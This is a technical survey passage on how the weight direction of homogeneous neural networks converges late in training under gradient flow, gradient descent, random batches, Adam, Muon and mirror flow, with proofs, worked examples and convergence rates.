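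Bolte and colleagues construct a convex function of two variables, with two continuous derivatives, that has no desingularising function. Kurdyka proved in 1998 that every differentiable definable function on a bounded domain does have one. The proof considers, at each small height z, the points where f = z and the gradient norm is at most twice the smallest at that height. These points are nearly the flattest at their height, so the inequality is hardest to satisfy there. Because they form a definable set, a standard lemma gives a smooth definable curve that runs through the set down to height 0. Ψ(z) can then be twice the length of this curve from its lower end up to height z. Height changes along the curve at a rate no greater than the gradient norm, so the curve must travel far to gain height where the function is nearly flat. This makes Ψ steep there, as the inequality requires.

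### Why earlier theorems did not apply

The closest precedent is *Proof of the gradient conjecture of R. Thom* (Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński, 2000), which proved that if gradient flow on an analytic function converges to a point, the direction from which it approaches also converges. The proof shows that the path has finite length when projected onto a sphere around that point. Network weights go to infinity instead, but the same question arises about their projection onto a sphere, and Grandjean had already adapted the ideas to such paths.

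These results needed the function to be either analytic or definable in a polynomially bounded structure, one in which no function of a single variable eventually outgrows every power. A ReLU network trained with the exponential or logistic loss meets neither condition. ReLU has a kink, so it isn't analytic, and both losses involve the exponential, which outgrows every power.

Ji and Telgarsky therefore proved versions of the inequalities for functions with kinks, on unbounded domains, definable in structures that contain the exponential. At a kink, they use the shortest generalised gradient instead of the ordinary gradient. Lyu and Li had to assume the chain rule, but Ji and Telgarsky do not, because Davis and colleagues proved it for locally Lipschitz definable functions in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018).

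### Margin growth against distance travelled

The proof follows the smoothed margin M, which never decreases in the late phase and has a finite limit M_∞. Let D be the distance that the direction has travelled on the unit sphere. The goal is a desingularising function Ψ and a constant c for which, late in training,

dD/dt ≤ −c · (d/dt) Ψ(M_∞ − M).

Integrating from a late time t_0 shows that the total distance the direction travels after t_0 is at most c Ψ(M_∞ − M(t_0)), which is finite. The direction can move only as M gets closer to its limit, and the remaining gap is finite.

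The short argument for gradient flow doesn't apply directly, because the weights descend the loss R and not the gap M_∞ − M. The two gradients have to be compared piece by piece. Let M_r and M_⊥ be the sizes of the radial and tangential parts of the gradient of M, and let R_r and R_⊥ be the same for the loss. For a differentiable network,

dM/dt = M_r R_r + M_⊥ R_⊥ and dD/dt = R_⊥/ρ,

where ρ is the norm of the weights. The products have plus signs because the tangential part of ∇M is parallel to that of −∇R, while both radial parts point outward or vanish. Dividing one equation by the other gives the growth of the margin per unit of distance travelled:

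dM/dD = ρ (M_⊥ + M_r R_r/R_⊥).

Neither term is ever negative, so it is enough for one of them to be large.

The radial part M_r has a simple form under the exponential loss. Let p_i = e^(−q_i)/R be example i's share of the total loss, and let h = p_1 ln(1/p_1) + … + p_n ln(1/p_n) be the entropy of these shares, which lies between 0 and ln n. Euler's identity then gives

M_r = L h/ρ^(L+1).

So M_r shrinks quickly as the weights grow. The proof splits according to whether M_⊥ is larger or smaller than ρ^(L/3) M_r. (The exact power is a matter of convenience, and Ji and Telgarsky also include a constant.)

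**The tangential part dominates.** Suppose M_⊥ is at least ρ^(L/3) M_r. Dropping the second term leaves dM/dD ≥ ρ M_⊥, which is at least half of ρ‖∇M‖ once ρ exceeds 1. The factor ρ converts units: turning the direction through a small angle δ means moving the weights by ρδ. What the proof needs here is the inequality

Ψ'(M_∞ − M) ρ ‖∇M‖ ≥ 1

at all points where the tangential part dominates, M is close enough to M_∞ and ρ exceeds 1. It follows that dD ≤ 2Ψ'(M_∞ − M) dM.

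Ji and Telgarsky prove this with another curve of nearly flattest points, which may now extend to infinity. The direction of the points on such a curve is a definable function, so it has a limit. A definable curve that converges also has finite length, since it cannot reverse infinitely often like the back-and-forth angle in the previous section. The curve's total sideways movement is therefore finite. Its outward movement is harder to bound, because a step from norm r to r + dr counts as dr/r on the relevant scale, and the integral of dr/r to infinity diverges. But where the tangential part dominates, the radial slope is smaller by a factor of r^(L/3), so outward movement contributes only dr/r^(1+L/3), which has a finite integral.

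**The radial part matters more.** Now suppose M_⊥ is smaller than ρ^(L/3) M_r. Since M_r is itself tiny, M_⊥ is below L (ln n) ρ^(−2L/3−1). The gradient of ln(1/R) points the same way as the velocity of the weights. Its tangential part is ρ^L M_⊥, while its radial part is at least L M ρ^(L−1). The angle α between the weights and the negative gradient therefore satisfies

tan α ≤ (ln n / M) ρ^(−2L/3).

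At such moments, the weights are moving almost straight outward. Measured against s = ln ρ, the direction moves at speed tan α. The integral of ρ^(−2L/3) = e^(−2Ls/3) over s is finite, so the direction travels a finite total distance at these moments.

This direct integration is enough to show that the path has finite length. Ji and Telgarsky's proof is longer because it uses a second Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality for this case. They derive it by mapping far-away points into a bounded region and applying the bounded version there. The difference between the derivatives of the two desingularising functions is definable, so it cannot keep changing sign near zero. One function therefore has the larger derivative everywhere near zero, which gives a single Ψ for the whole path. The direct integration resembles a remark by Kurdyka and colleagues that a power of the distance is enough to control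 the path when radial motion dominates.

Training may switch between the two cases any number of times, but the total distance covered during the tangential moments is at most 2Ψ(M_∞ − M(t_0)), because M never decreases and so never crosses the same range of values twice. Adding the finite distance from the other case shows that the path has finite length.

The two-point linear example from the first section ends up in the radial case. Late in training, M_r is about 0.50/ρ² and M_⊥ is about 0.55/ρ², so M_⊥/M_r stays near 1.1 while the threshold ρ^(1/3) grows. At t = 10⁶, the norm is about 15.8, and the bound on tan α limits further movement of the direction to 0.19 radians. The actual remaining distance is about 0.04 radians.

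The proof shows that a desingularising function Ψ exists but does not compute it, so no general estimate of the convergence rate is available. In structures that contain the exponential function, Ψ can shrink as slowly as 1/√(ln(1/z)), which is still 0.1 when z is e^(−100). Ψ may also depend on the network's depth, so the theorem does not imply that directions converge equally fast in networks with two layers and fifty layers, although it applies to both.

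### What else converges

Because a network's output depends continuously on its weights, when the direction converges, so does each training example's normalised margin, q_i/ρ^L. Before this theorem, only the smallest normalised margin was known to converge. The output on any input x, divided by ρ^L, also converges, so the predicted label for x eventually stops changing unless the limiting network outputs exactly zero at x.

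Lyu and Li's earlier result about limit points implies that the direction's single limit is, after rescaling, a KKT point of the max-margin problem. The first two of the five steps from training to generalisation therefore hold at every depth under gradient flow. The theorem doesn't determine which KKT point training reaches, and different starting weights may lead to different ones.

### Alignment of the weights with the gradient

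Ji and Telgarsky prove in their second theorem that the angle α between the weights and the negative gradient of the loss tends to zero. The theorem also assumes that the gradients of the network's outputs are locally Lipschitz. Deep linear networks and networks with squared ReLU activations meet this assumption, but ReLU networks don't, because their gradients jump at the kinks.

The bound on the integral of tan²α in the previous section implies that α becomes small at arbitrarily late times, but it doesn't prevent α from growing again in between. This is a concern because the smoothed margin approaches the smallest of the q_i, which has a kink wherever two of them tie for smallest. The gradient could in principle keep swinging between the gradients of the tied examples.

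To exclude this, Ji and Telgarsky follow a potential function. Write A = ln(1/R) for the numerator of M, and let

J = ‖∇A‖² / ρ^(2L−2).

By Euler's identity, the component of ∇A/ρ^(L−1) along the weights tends to L M_∞. Since ∇A points the same way as the negative gradient of the loss, √J cos α also tends to L M_∞. Late in training, J is therefore close to (L M_∞)² when α is small and well above it when α is larger. If α became small and then large again, J would have to increase.

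It cannot climb far. When the outputs have locally Lipschitz gradients, their second derivatives are bounded on the unit sphere wherever they exist, and a calculation gives

dJ/ds ≤ K sin²α

for some constant K. The contribution from weight shifting between examples has a helpful sign, because A is a concave function of the q_i, and homogeneity controls the remaining terms. The integral of sin²α over s is finite, so after a late enough time J can rise only by an arbitrarily small amount. Wait for the next moment at which α is small, and it stays small from then on.

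This argument works without definability if the outputs have two continuous derivatives, so alignment holds even for the Mexican hat function. It is not clear how to deduce alignment from convergence to a KKT point. Ji and Telgarsky used both theorems to prove margin-maximisation results for deep linear networks and, under an extra condition, for two-layer squared-ReLU networks.

They also say that alignment stabilises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. But saliency maps use the gradient with respect to the input, and the theorem concerns the gradient with respect to the weights. The pattern in the maps settles because the weight direction converges, provided that the input gradient depends continuously on the weights at the limit and isn't zero there.

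### Experiments inside and outside the theory

In the first experiment, Ji and Telgarsky labelled points in the plane with a random network, deleted those with small margins, and appended a constant 1 to each input to act as a first-layer bias. They then trained a two-layer network with 10,000 squared-ReLU neurons by plain gradient descent. The output weights were fixed random signs, which makes the network homogeneous of order 2 in the trained weights, so both theorems cover it except for the finite step size.

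They plotted the network's output over the whole plane at the first moment of perfect training accuracy and again after much longer training. The two plots differ visibly. Both also differ from the max-margin solution of the corresponding neural tangent kernel, a linear model that keeps each neuron's initial on-off pattern fixed. Even in a very wide network, the classifier that first fits the data can therefore differ visibly from the one that training approaches.

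The second set of experiments used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. One network was a simplified AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, with its biases removed to make it homogeneous of order 5. The others were an unmodified DenseNet and an unmodified ResNet, whose skip connections and biases put them outside the theory. Training used random batches of 512 images, without momentum or weight decay, and continued until the loss was 10^(−8) or less. The step size grew as the loss fell.

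For every image, they tracked the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, divided by the median of the non-negative values across the data set. They plotted these margins against the logarithm of the inverse loss instead of the number of steps. Any curve plotted against steps could look flat if the step size shrank rapidly. The margins levelled off in all three networks, including the two that the theorem does not cover.

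The CIFAR-10 curves are encouraging but indirect evidence that the direction converges. Stable margins on the training images don't prove a stable direction, since many different weights can produce the same margins, and dividing by the median hides any drift that affects all images equally. A loss of 10^(−8) is also not very late by the standards of this subject, since the normalised margin in Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment was still rising at far lower losses. Still, the curves show nothing erratic over the range they cover, even with random batches and ten classes, neither of which the proof allows.

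### The problems left open in 2020

Ji and Telgarsky asked for extensions to networks that are not homogeneous, to gradient descent with finite steps and random batches, and to adaptive methods such as AdaGrad. They expected their tools to extend directly to the cross-entropy loss with several classes. They also left open how fast the direction converges, when the limit has the largest possible margin, and what their results imply for generalisation. A reviewer of their paper had asked whether the direction might take exponentially long to stabilise, which the finite-length theorem does not determine.

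Cai and colleagues proved that the path of the direction also has finite length for the nearly homogeneous networks described in the first section. They subtract a correction from the numerator of the smoothed margin to account for the departure from exact scaling. The correction is a polynomial in the weight norm, of lower degree than the output. They then use the same kind of desingularising function. Their condition on the starting loss is stricter because the loss must also be small compared with the correction. The theorem still does not cover the standard DenseNet and ResNet, because both contain normalisation layers.

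*Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) also applies the inequality for unbounded domains, but to the early stage of training. If a network starts from very small weights, their direction can converge while the weights are still close to zero and the network has not yet fitted the data.

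## Finite steps, random batches and other training methods

In practice, training takes finite steps, usually estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, and often rescales it with an optimiser such as Adam. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem does not cover any of these practices. Its proof depends on a smoothed margin that never decreases, but a finite step can lower it by overshooting or by crossing a kink in a ReLU network.

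### Gradient descent on smooth networks

Lyu and Li proved a version of their theorem for gradient descent in the same 2019 paper. As under gradient flow, every limit point of the direction is a KKT point after rescaling, but the theorem also assumes that the output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights everywhere except at the origin and that the step size η is small enough.

Both assumptions come from a standard estimate. One step changes the loss R by roughly

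−η‖∇R‖² + ½ η² β ‖∇R‖²,

where β is the largest curvature of the loss near the step. The loss falls if ηβ is below 2. For a smooth homogeneous network of order L with weight norm ρ, the first derivatives of the output are at most a constant times ρ^(L−1), and the second derivatives at most a constant times ρ^(L−2). Under the exponential loss, β is then at most a constant times R ρ^(2L−2). Since ρ^L is comparable to ln(1/R), the curvature shrinks almost as fast as the loss, and a fixed step becomes safer as training goes on. The theorem even allows steps that grow almost in proportion to 1/R.

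The gradient jumps at a ReLU kink, so no finite β exists and the estimate fails. The theorem covers the activation z² and powers of ReLU higher than the second, but not squared ReLU, because its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at zero.

### Random batches and kinks

Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, analyse ReLU networks trained on random batches with a constant step size. They study directly how one step changes the weight direction, without using a smoothed margin.

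Take the exponential loss and, for now, the full training set. As before, ω is the current direction and p_i = e^(−q_i)/R is example i's share of the total loss. Let g_i be the gradient of y_i f(ω; x_i) with respect to the weights. By homogeneity, the gradient at the actual weights is ρ^(L−1) times the gradient at ω. Dividing the updated weights by the old norm therefore gives

ω + h (p_1 g_1 + … + p_n g_n), with h = η R ρ^(L−2).

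Rescaling this vector to unit length removes the sum's component along ω, up to an error of order h². As the weights grow, the shares p_i concentrate on the examples with the smallest margin, and the weighted sum approaches a generalised gradient of the margin. The direction therefore moves along the unit sphere so as to increase the normalised margin, with an effective step size of h.

This effective step h tends to zero even though η is constant, because R falls exponentially in ρ^L. Its sum over all steps is infinite, because ln ρ grows by at most a constant multiple of h at each step and the norm ρ goes to infinity. Convergence theorems for noisy, non-smooth descent normally require the user to choose a step-size schedule with these two properties.

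A random batch adds an error to each step, with mean zero and size at most a constant times h. Over many shrinking steps these errors average out, so the direction follows the continuous flow. That flow raises the normalised margin everywhere except at KKT directions. Schechtman and Schreuder conclude that, with probability 1, the normalised margin converges to a positive limit and the distance from the direction to the set of KKT directions tends to zero.

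Their theorem also covers the values that automatic differentiation returns at kinks, which are not always true generalised gradients. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 returns 0 at z = 0. With such values, the set that the direction approaches can contain points that are not KKT points in Lyu and Li's sense.

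Schechtman and Schreuder's main assumption is that the normalised margin stays above some positive number from some step onwards. Under gradient flow, this holds once the loss is low enough, because the smoothed margin can't fall afterwards. With kinks and random batches, one bad step can undo a perfect fit, so they have to assume that the fit lasts. They need no upper limit on η, but a large η makes the assumption less likely to hold.

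This conclusion is weaker than convergence to a single limit, because the direction could keep drifting along a continuum of KKT points, such as the arc of solutions in the earlier two-neuron example. It can't drift this way if the KKT directions are isolated from one another, because its movement per step tends to zero. For linear classifiers, Nacson and colleagues had already proved convergence to the max-margin direction with random batches and a fixed step size.

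### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

For a homogeneous network, Euler's identity makes θ·∇f equal to L f. Cai and colleagues call a network near-homogeneous of order L if this identity fails by no more than a lower-order amount,

|θ·∇f − L f| ≤ p′(ρ),

where p is a polynomial of degree at most L with non-negative coefficients. They also require the output and its gradient to grow no faster than ρ^L and ρ^(L−1).

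Take again the single neuron with two biases, f = a ReLU(u·x + b) + d. Here θ·∇f = 2f − d, so the order is 2 and the error is |d|, which is at most ρ. For this network the smoothed margin becomes N/ρ², with N = ln(1/R) − ρ, and a short calculation shows why subtracting ρ is the right correction. Let v be the speed at which ρ grows under gradient flow. The inexact Euler identity gives

v ≥ R (2 ln(1/R) − ρ)/ρ.

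The loss falls at a rate of at least v², so ln(1/R) grows at a rate of at least v²/R, which is at least v (2 ln(1/R) − ρ)/ρ. Subtracting v, the growth rate of ρ itself, leaves

dN/dt ≥ 2vN/ρ.

The relative growth rate of N is therefore at least 2v/ρ, which is exactly that of ρ². The ratio N/ρ² cannot fall.

The argument requires N to be positive, which means R < e^(−ρ). This loss threshold is much stricter than the condition R < 1 for homogeneous networks. At a weight norm of 10, the total loss must be below 0.000045. Weights that meet the threshold exist whenever the leading part of the network can separate the data, because multiplying separating weights by c increases ln(1/R) roughly in proportion to c², but ρ only in proportion to c. This does not guarantee that training reaches the threshold by itself. Cai and colleagues prove that it does for one two-layer leaky-ReLU network with skip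 connections, started from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

The definition extends to deep networks through rules for combining layers. ResNet-50 without batch normalisation is near-homogeneous of order 50, even with its skip connections. Once such a network is below the threshold, its weight direction converges to a single limit under gradient flow with the exponential loss, even if the network uses ReLU.

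Identifying the limiting direction requires a smoother network. Far from the origin, a near-homogeneous network resembles its homogenisation, the limit of f(rθ; x)/r^L as r goes to infinity. In the single-neuron example, the output bias d disappears from the homogenisation. Cai and colleagues show that the limiting direction is a KKT direction of the max-margin problem for the homogenised network. This result also assumes that the network's gradient approaches the gradient of its homogenisation, and that the latter is continuous away from the origin. ReLU networks do not satisfy this assumption, and neither do GELU networks, because GELU approaches ReLU at large scale. For a ResNet with ReLU activations and no normalisation, the theorem therefore shows that the direction converges, but not that the limit is a KKT point.

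Cai and colleagues also prove that the weight direction converges to a single limit under gradient descent with finite steps. The network must be twice differentiable, with second derivatives bounded by a constant times ρ^(L−2) + 1. The theorem allows any step size η, but it applies only after the loss falls below a threshold proportional to 1/η, so with a larger step it applies later. To account for the error from finite steps, they multiply the numerator N by e^(−2/N), a factor that rises towards 1 as the loss falls. Smooth homogeneous networks are a special case, so for them the theorem strengthens Lyu and Li's result about limit points to a single limit.

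The bound on second derivatives excludes some networks besides ReLU ones, such as a two-layer GELU network with both layers trained. This network has order 2, so the bound is a constant, but where u·x = 0, the second derivative of a·GELU(u·x) with respect to u has size about 0.8|a|‖x‖², which grows with |a|. If the output weights stay fixed, the order is 1 and this problem does not arise. Cubed ReLU and squared softplus (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU) satisfy the bound with both layers trained.

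### Adam and Muon

Adam is probably the most familiar optimiser for large models, and Muon is a newer one designed for weight matrices. Both change the geometry of the steps, which changes the max-margin problem.

Steepest descent in a given norm takes the step of norm 1 that lowers the loss most to first order. In the Euclidean norm, this is a step along the negative gradient. In the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, every coordinate moves by the same amount and only the sign of its gradient matters. For a matrix, the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Steepest descent in this norm keeps the singular vectors of the negative gradient and sets all its singular values to 1. Muon does this with a running average of gradients. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square,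 separately for each weight. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to the sign of the gradient.

Gronich and Vardi prove that if the direction converges to a limit with positive margin, that limit is a KKT direction of the max-margin problem with a different norm in place of the Euclidean one:

- For Adam, it is the largest absolute value of any weight.
- For Muon, it is the largest spectral norm of any layer.
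- For Muon on the matrices and Adam on the remaining weights, it is the larger of those two quantities, with the spectral norm multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's.

They list whether the direction converges for Adam and Muon as an open question. For steepest descent without momentum, they don't need to assume convergence to show that every limit point is a KKT direction in the corresponding norm.

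The two-point example shows why the assumption is needed. With inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), the Euclidean problem has the single solution (1, ½). The ℓ∞ problem is to minimise the larger of |w1| and |w2| subject to w1 ≥ 1 and 2w2 ≥ 1. Every point with w1 = 1 and w2 between ½ and 1 solves it. So even for a linear classifier, the solutions of the ℓ∞ problem may not all have the same direction. Sign descent increases both weights at the same rate, so the weight direction converges to that of (1, 1).

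The theorems assume continuous time and networks with continuous first derivatives. The learning rate must decay faster than t^(1/L−1), but its integral over time must be infinite. A rate of 1/t meets both conditions for every L above 1. The decay makes the outputs change more and more slowly, so the old gradients in the running averages grow closer to the current one. For ReLU networks, the theorems also require the suitably scaled gradients of the outputs to converge. Gronich and Vardi report that this condition appears to fail in their ReLU experiments.

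Gronich and Vardi's version of Adam also leaves out the small constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero. They omit it because in practice training stops long before the constant matters. If it is kept, it eventually dominates the denominator, because the gradients tend to zero, and Adam then behaves like ordinary gradient descent. So Wang and colleagues, who kept the constant in 2021 but omitted momentum in the numerator, obtained the Euclidean norm.

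In their experiments, two-layer networks learned to tell odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images, and training stopped at a loss of 10^(−8). Plain gradient methods, Adam-like methods and Muon each achieved the largest margin of the kind associated with that method. This held for squared ReLU, which the theory covers, and for ordinary ReLU.

Gronich and Vardi report that the weight direction's cosine similarity to its final value stayed above 0.99 throughout the second half of training, which they offer as evidence that the direction converges. This evidence is weak, partly because a cosine of 0.99 still allows an angle of 8 degrees. Their learning rate also fell as t^(−0.8), so the second half of training contained only about 15% of the total step length, and even a direction that never settles would have moved little in that time.

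### Mirror flow

Mirror flow changes the geometry in another way. It picks a strictly convex function P of the weights, called the potential, and follows

d∇P(θ)/dt = −∇R(θ).

With P = ½‖θ‖² this is gradient flow. Jacobs and Montúfar analyse two other families for homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks.

The first is the hyperbolic entropy, under which each weight θ_i moves at a rate −√(θ_i² + λ) ∂R/∂θ_i for some constant λ > 0. Large weights move faster, which widens the gap between large and small weights. In the max-margin problem, the sum of the absolute values of the weights (the ℓ1 norm) replaces the Euclidean norm. The second family uses P = (1/p)(|θ_1|^p + … + |θ_m|^p) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², with p at least 2. When p is above 2, large weights move more slowly, which narrows the gap, and the ℓp norm replaces the Euclidean norm.

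In a two-layer ReLU network, the change of norm affects how many neurons the solution uses. If s_j is the size of neuron j's output weight times the norm of its input weights, the quantity to minimise is the sum of √s_j for the hyperbolic entropy and the sum of s_j^(p/2) for the other family. Splitting one neuron of size 1 into four of size ¼ raises the sum from 1 to 2 under the hyperbolic entropy and lowers it from 1 to ½ when p = 3. For gradient flow, where p = 2, the split leaves the sum unchanged. When Jacobs and Montúfar trained 100-neuron networks to imitate a three-neuron network, the hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights on a few neurons and p = 3 spread them over many, as expected.

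Their theorems state that the direction converges to a KKT point. For the ℓp family, however, the proof in the appendix shows only that every limit point is a KKT point. For the hyperbolic entropy, they write each weight as a product u_i v_i, so that mirror flow on θ corresponds to gradient flow on u and v. They then apply Lyu and Li's theorem, which also concerns limit points. The same substitution also allows Ji and Telgarsky's theorem to be applied, because the network is homogeneous of order 2L as a function of u and v, and is definable if the original network is. The direction of (u, v) then has a single limit, and so does the direction of θ.

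### Three points and two neurons, solved exactly

For one very small ReLU classifier, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, work out the limit of gradient descent with large steps. Its training inputs are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1, so no linear classifier can fit them. The network has three weights,

f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g,

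and is homogeneous of order 1. They train it with the logistic loss, and they used Anthropic's model Claude to derive and check parts of the proofs.

Every perfect classifier has |w| > |b|. In that region, each outer point switches on exactly one neuron, while the middle point switches on both neurons if b > 0 and neither if b ≤ 0. The margins are therefore

|w| + b + g at the outer points, and −2 ReLU(b) − g at the middle point.

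By symmetry, we can assume w is positive. The max-margin solution is then (w, b, g) = (2, 0, −1), where all three margins equal 1. This solution lies on the kink at b = 0.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the weights stay in the region |w| > |b|, then gradient descent with any constant step η satisfies, after t steps,

(|w|, b, g) = (2, 0, −1) ln t + (ln(η²/3), 0, ln(3/η)) + a remainder that tends to zero.

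The direction converges to (2, 0, −1)/√5, and the decision boundary tends to |x| = ½, halfway between the classes. The weights stay in the region if the step is at most |w|/2, with |w| measured at the start. The direction converges to the same limit when the step grows with the weights as κ|w|, for any κ up to ¼.

According to the formula, late in training b rises by about 2/t at each step while it is zero or negative, and falls by about 4/t once it is positive. It therefore zigzags around the kink at zero, with two steps up for every step down. The gradient at the middle point keeps alternating between two values, so the condition that Gronich and Vardi need for ReLU networks fails in this example.

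The zigzag also makes the path of the direction infinitely long. The weight norm is about √5 ln t, so each step moves the direction by at least about 2/(√5 t ln t), and the sum of 1/(t ln t) over all t diverges. The direction still converges because the movements largely cancel. Ji and Telgarsky's method, which bounds the length of the path, therefore can't be extended in general to ReLU networks trained with constant finite steps. Schechtman and Schreuder's approach works here because, for positive w, only one KKT direction has positive margin, so approaching the set of KKT points implies a single limit.

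A single step can also undo a fit. At (w, b, g) = (4, 0.2, −0.7), the network classifies all three points correctly and the total loss is 0.61, below the logistic threshold of ln 2. One step from there with η = 16 takes w to 4.9 and b to −12.5. Both neurons are then off at all three points, so w and b receive no further gradient. Only g can still change, and no value of g brings the total loss below ln(27/4), about 1.91. Schechtman and Schreuder's assumption of a lasting positive margin rules out this kind of failure.

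Large steps can also bring the loss close to zero while the direction is still far from its limit. From (0.2, 0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 1.94, a step with η = 256 raises the loss to 96, and the next step cuts it to about 1.6 × 10^(−14). The normalised margin is then only 0.11, compared with a maximum of 0.45. Each later step with the same η changes the weights by less than 10^(−11).

It is unclear how much of this carries over to larger networks. When the two neurons have independent input weights, even gradient flow can leave the region that contains the perfect classifiers. For this case, Nguyen and colleagues prove only a bound on the loss, which holds when the starting weights are near the max-margin direction. They also trained networks with 16 hidden neurons to tell the digit 3 from the digit 5. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the data and kept fitting it, and the other seven ended with every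 hidden neuron off. In the examples they plotted, neurons were still switching on and off late in training.

The table lists what these works prove about the direction. "Set of limits" means that the work proves every limit point is a KKT direction in the method's norm, but does not prove that there is only one limit point. All the results concern training after the network has fitted the data.

| Method | Network class | Smoothness in the weights | Single limit or set of limits | Source |
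|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Homogeneous, definable | ReLU allowed | Single limit | Ji and Telgarsky |
| Gradient flow | Near-homogeneous, definable, loss below a stricter threshold | ReLU allowed; more needed to show that the limit is a KKT direction | Single limit | Cai and colleagues |
| Gradient descent, small steps | Homogeneous | Two continuous derivatives | Set of limits | Lyu and Li |
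| Gradient descent, any constant step once the loss is low enough | Near-homogeneous, definable | Twice differentiable, with bounded growth of second derivatives | Single limit | Cai and colleagues |
| Gradient descent with or without random batches, constant step | Homogeneous, definable, margin assumed to stay positive | ReLU allowed | Set of limits | Schechtman and Schreuder |
| Adam and Muon, continuous time, decaying learning rate | Homogeneous | One continuous derivative | Single limit assumed | Gronich and Vardi |
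| Mirror flow, ℓp family | Homogeneous | ReLU allowed | Set of limits | Jacobs and Montúfar |
| Mirror flow, hyperbolic entropy | Homogeneous, definable | ReLU allowed | Single limit, by substituting products for weights | Jacobs and Montúfar with Ji and Telgarsky |
| Gradient descent, large constant or growing steps | Three-weight classifier on three points | ReLU | Single limit, known explicitly | Nguyen and colleagues |

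## How slowly the direction converges

Late in training, the loss falls, the norm of the weights grows and their direction changes, all at different rates. For homogeneous networks of any depth, the rates at which the loss falls and the norm grows are known up to constant factors. No comparable theorem exists for the direction.

### The loss and the norm

In the late phase of gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss, Lyu and Li proved that

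- the loss is of order 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/L)), and
- the norm of the weights is of order (ln t)^(1/L).

For gradient descent on smooth networks the same rates hold with t replaced by T, the sum of the step sizes so far.

The rates follow from the smoothed margin M = ln(1/R)/ρ^L, where R is the loss and ρ the norm. The radial motion alone lowers the loss at a rate of at least (L R ln(1/R)/ρ)². Since M converges to a positive limit, ρ^L stays within a constant factor of ln(1/R), which gives

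−dR/dt ≥ constant × R² (ln(1/R))^(2−2/L).

The full gradient has size at most a constant times R ρ^(L−1), so an upper bound of the same form also holds. Solving for 1/R shows that it grows like t (ln t)^(2−2/L), so ln(1/R) and ρ^L both grow like ln t.

For L = 1 these are the rates for linear models, 1/t for the loss and ln t for the norm. With more layers, the loss falls slightly faster and the norm grows much more slowly. Ignoring constants, the norm reaches twice its value at t = 10^6 when t = 10^12 for L = 1, 10^24 for L = 2 and 10^192 for L = 5. But the network's smallest output on the training set grows like ln t at every depth.

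### Why the direction has no general rate

Soudry and colleagues showed that, for almost every linearly separable data set, the distance between the weight direction and its limit shrinks like 1/ln t. The cosine of the angle between them approaches 1 faster, with a gap of order 1/(ln t)², so plots of cosine similarity can make the direction look closer to its limit than it is.

For deep networks, the finite-length proof bounds the distance the direction has left to travel by a constant times Ψ(M_∞ − M), where M_∞ is the limit of M. Getting a rate from this bound would require knowing both Ψ and how fast M approaches its limit, and the proof gives neither. The direction can follow a path of finite length at almost any speed, so it could still have a distance of 1/ln ln t left to travel at time t.

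One of the two cases in that proof gives a rate. When the radial part of the margin's gradient matters more, the angle between the weights and the negative gradient is at most of order ρ^(−2L/3). If training eventually stayed in this case, the remaining distance would be at most of order (ln t)^(−2/3), but the theorem does not show that it does.

Lyu and Li prove a finite-time result, but it is very weak. It guarantees that the weights come within ε of satisfying the KKT equation at some moment before ln ρ has risen by a constant times 1/ε². If L = 2 and the smoothed margin can at most double, their inequality guarantees that the tangent of the angle between the weights and the negative gradient falls below 0.1 only once the norm ρ has grown by a factor of about 10^15. Because ln t grows like ρ², the training time at that point is a number with roughly 10^30 digits. Training may reach that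 angle far sooner, but nearly satisfying the KKT equation does not bound how far the direction is from its limit.

### Two neurons and two training points

Smorodinsky and colleagues found an exact rate by studying a very small network,

f(x) = ReLU(w1 x + b1) − ReLU(w2 x + b2).

The output weights are fixed, so the network is homogeneous of order 1. The training inputs are −1 and +1, with labels −1 and +1, and the loss is the average of the two exponential losses. The late phase therefore begins when the loss drops below 0.5.

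The only direction that satisfies the KKT conditions has (w1, b1, w2, b2) proportional to (1, 1, −1, 1). Between the two training points, the limiting network's output is proportional to x. Its decision boundary is at 0, so the input-space margin (the distance from a training point to the boundary) is 1, the largest possible. The only open question is how long training takes to converge to this direction.

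Once the loss is below 0.5, the first neuron must be on at +1 and the second at −1, since the network would otherwise get one of the points wrong. At first, either neuron may also be on at the other point, where its contribution has the wrong sign. Gradient descent reduces that contribution, and after finitely many steps each neuron is on only at its own point and stays that way.

Write a = w1 + b1 for the output at +1 and c = b2 − w2 for the size of the output at −1. With step size η, each step now makes these changes:

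- w1 and b1 both rise by (η/2) e^(−a).
- b2 rises, and w2 falls, by (η/2) e^(−c).

The boundary is the point where the two neurons cancel,

x* = (b2 − b1)/(w1 − w2).

The denominator equals (a + c)/2 plus a constant. Each step raises a by η e^(−a), so a approaches ln(ηt), and so does c. The denominator therefore grows like ln t.

The numerator behaves differently. Because w1 and b1 rise together, their difference k1 = w1 − b1 never changes, and neither does k2 = w2 + b2. In terms of these constants,

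b2 − b1 = (k1 + k2)/2 + (c − a)/2.

The last term vanishes as a and c approach each other, leaving a constant set by the initial weights. Training divides this imbalance by a slowly growing number but never removes it.

After t steps, the boundary is about 0.5/ln t from its best position, which is still 0.036 after a million steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, to about 10^12. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that for any fixed step size up to 0.5 and almost every starting point with loss below 0.5, the gap between the input-space margin and its optimum is of order 1/ln t.

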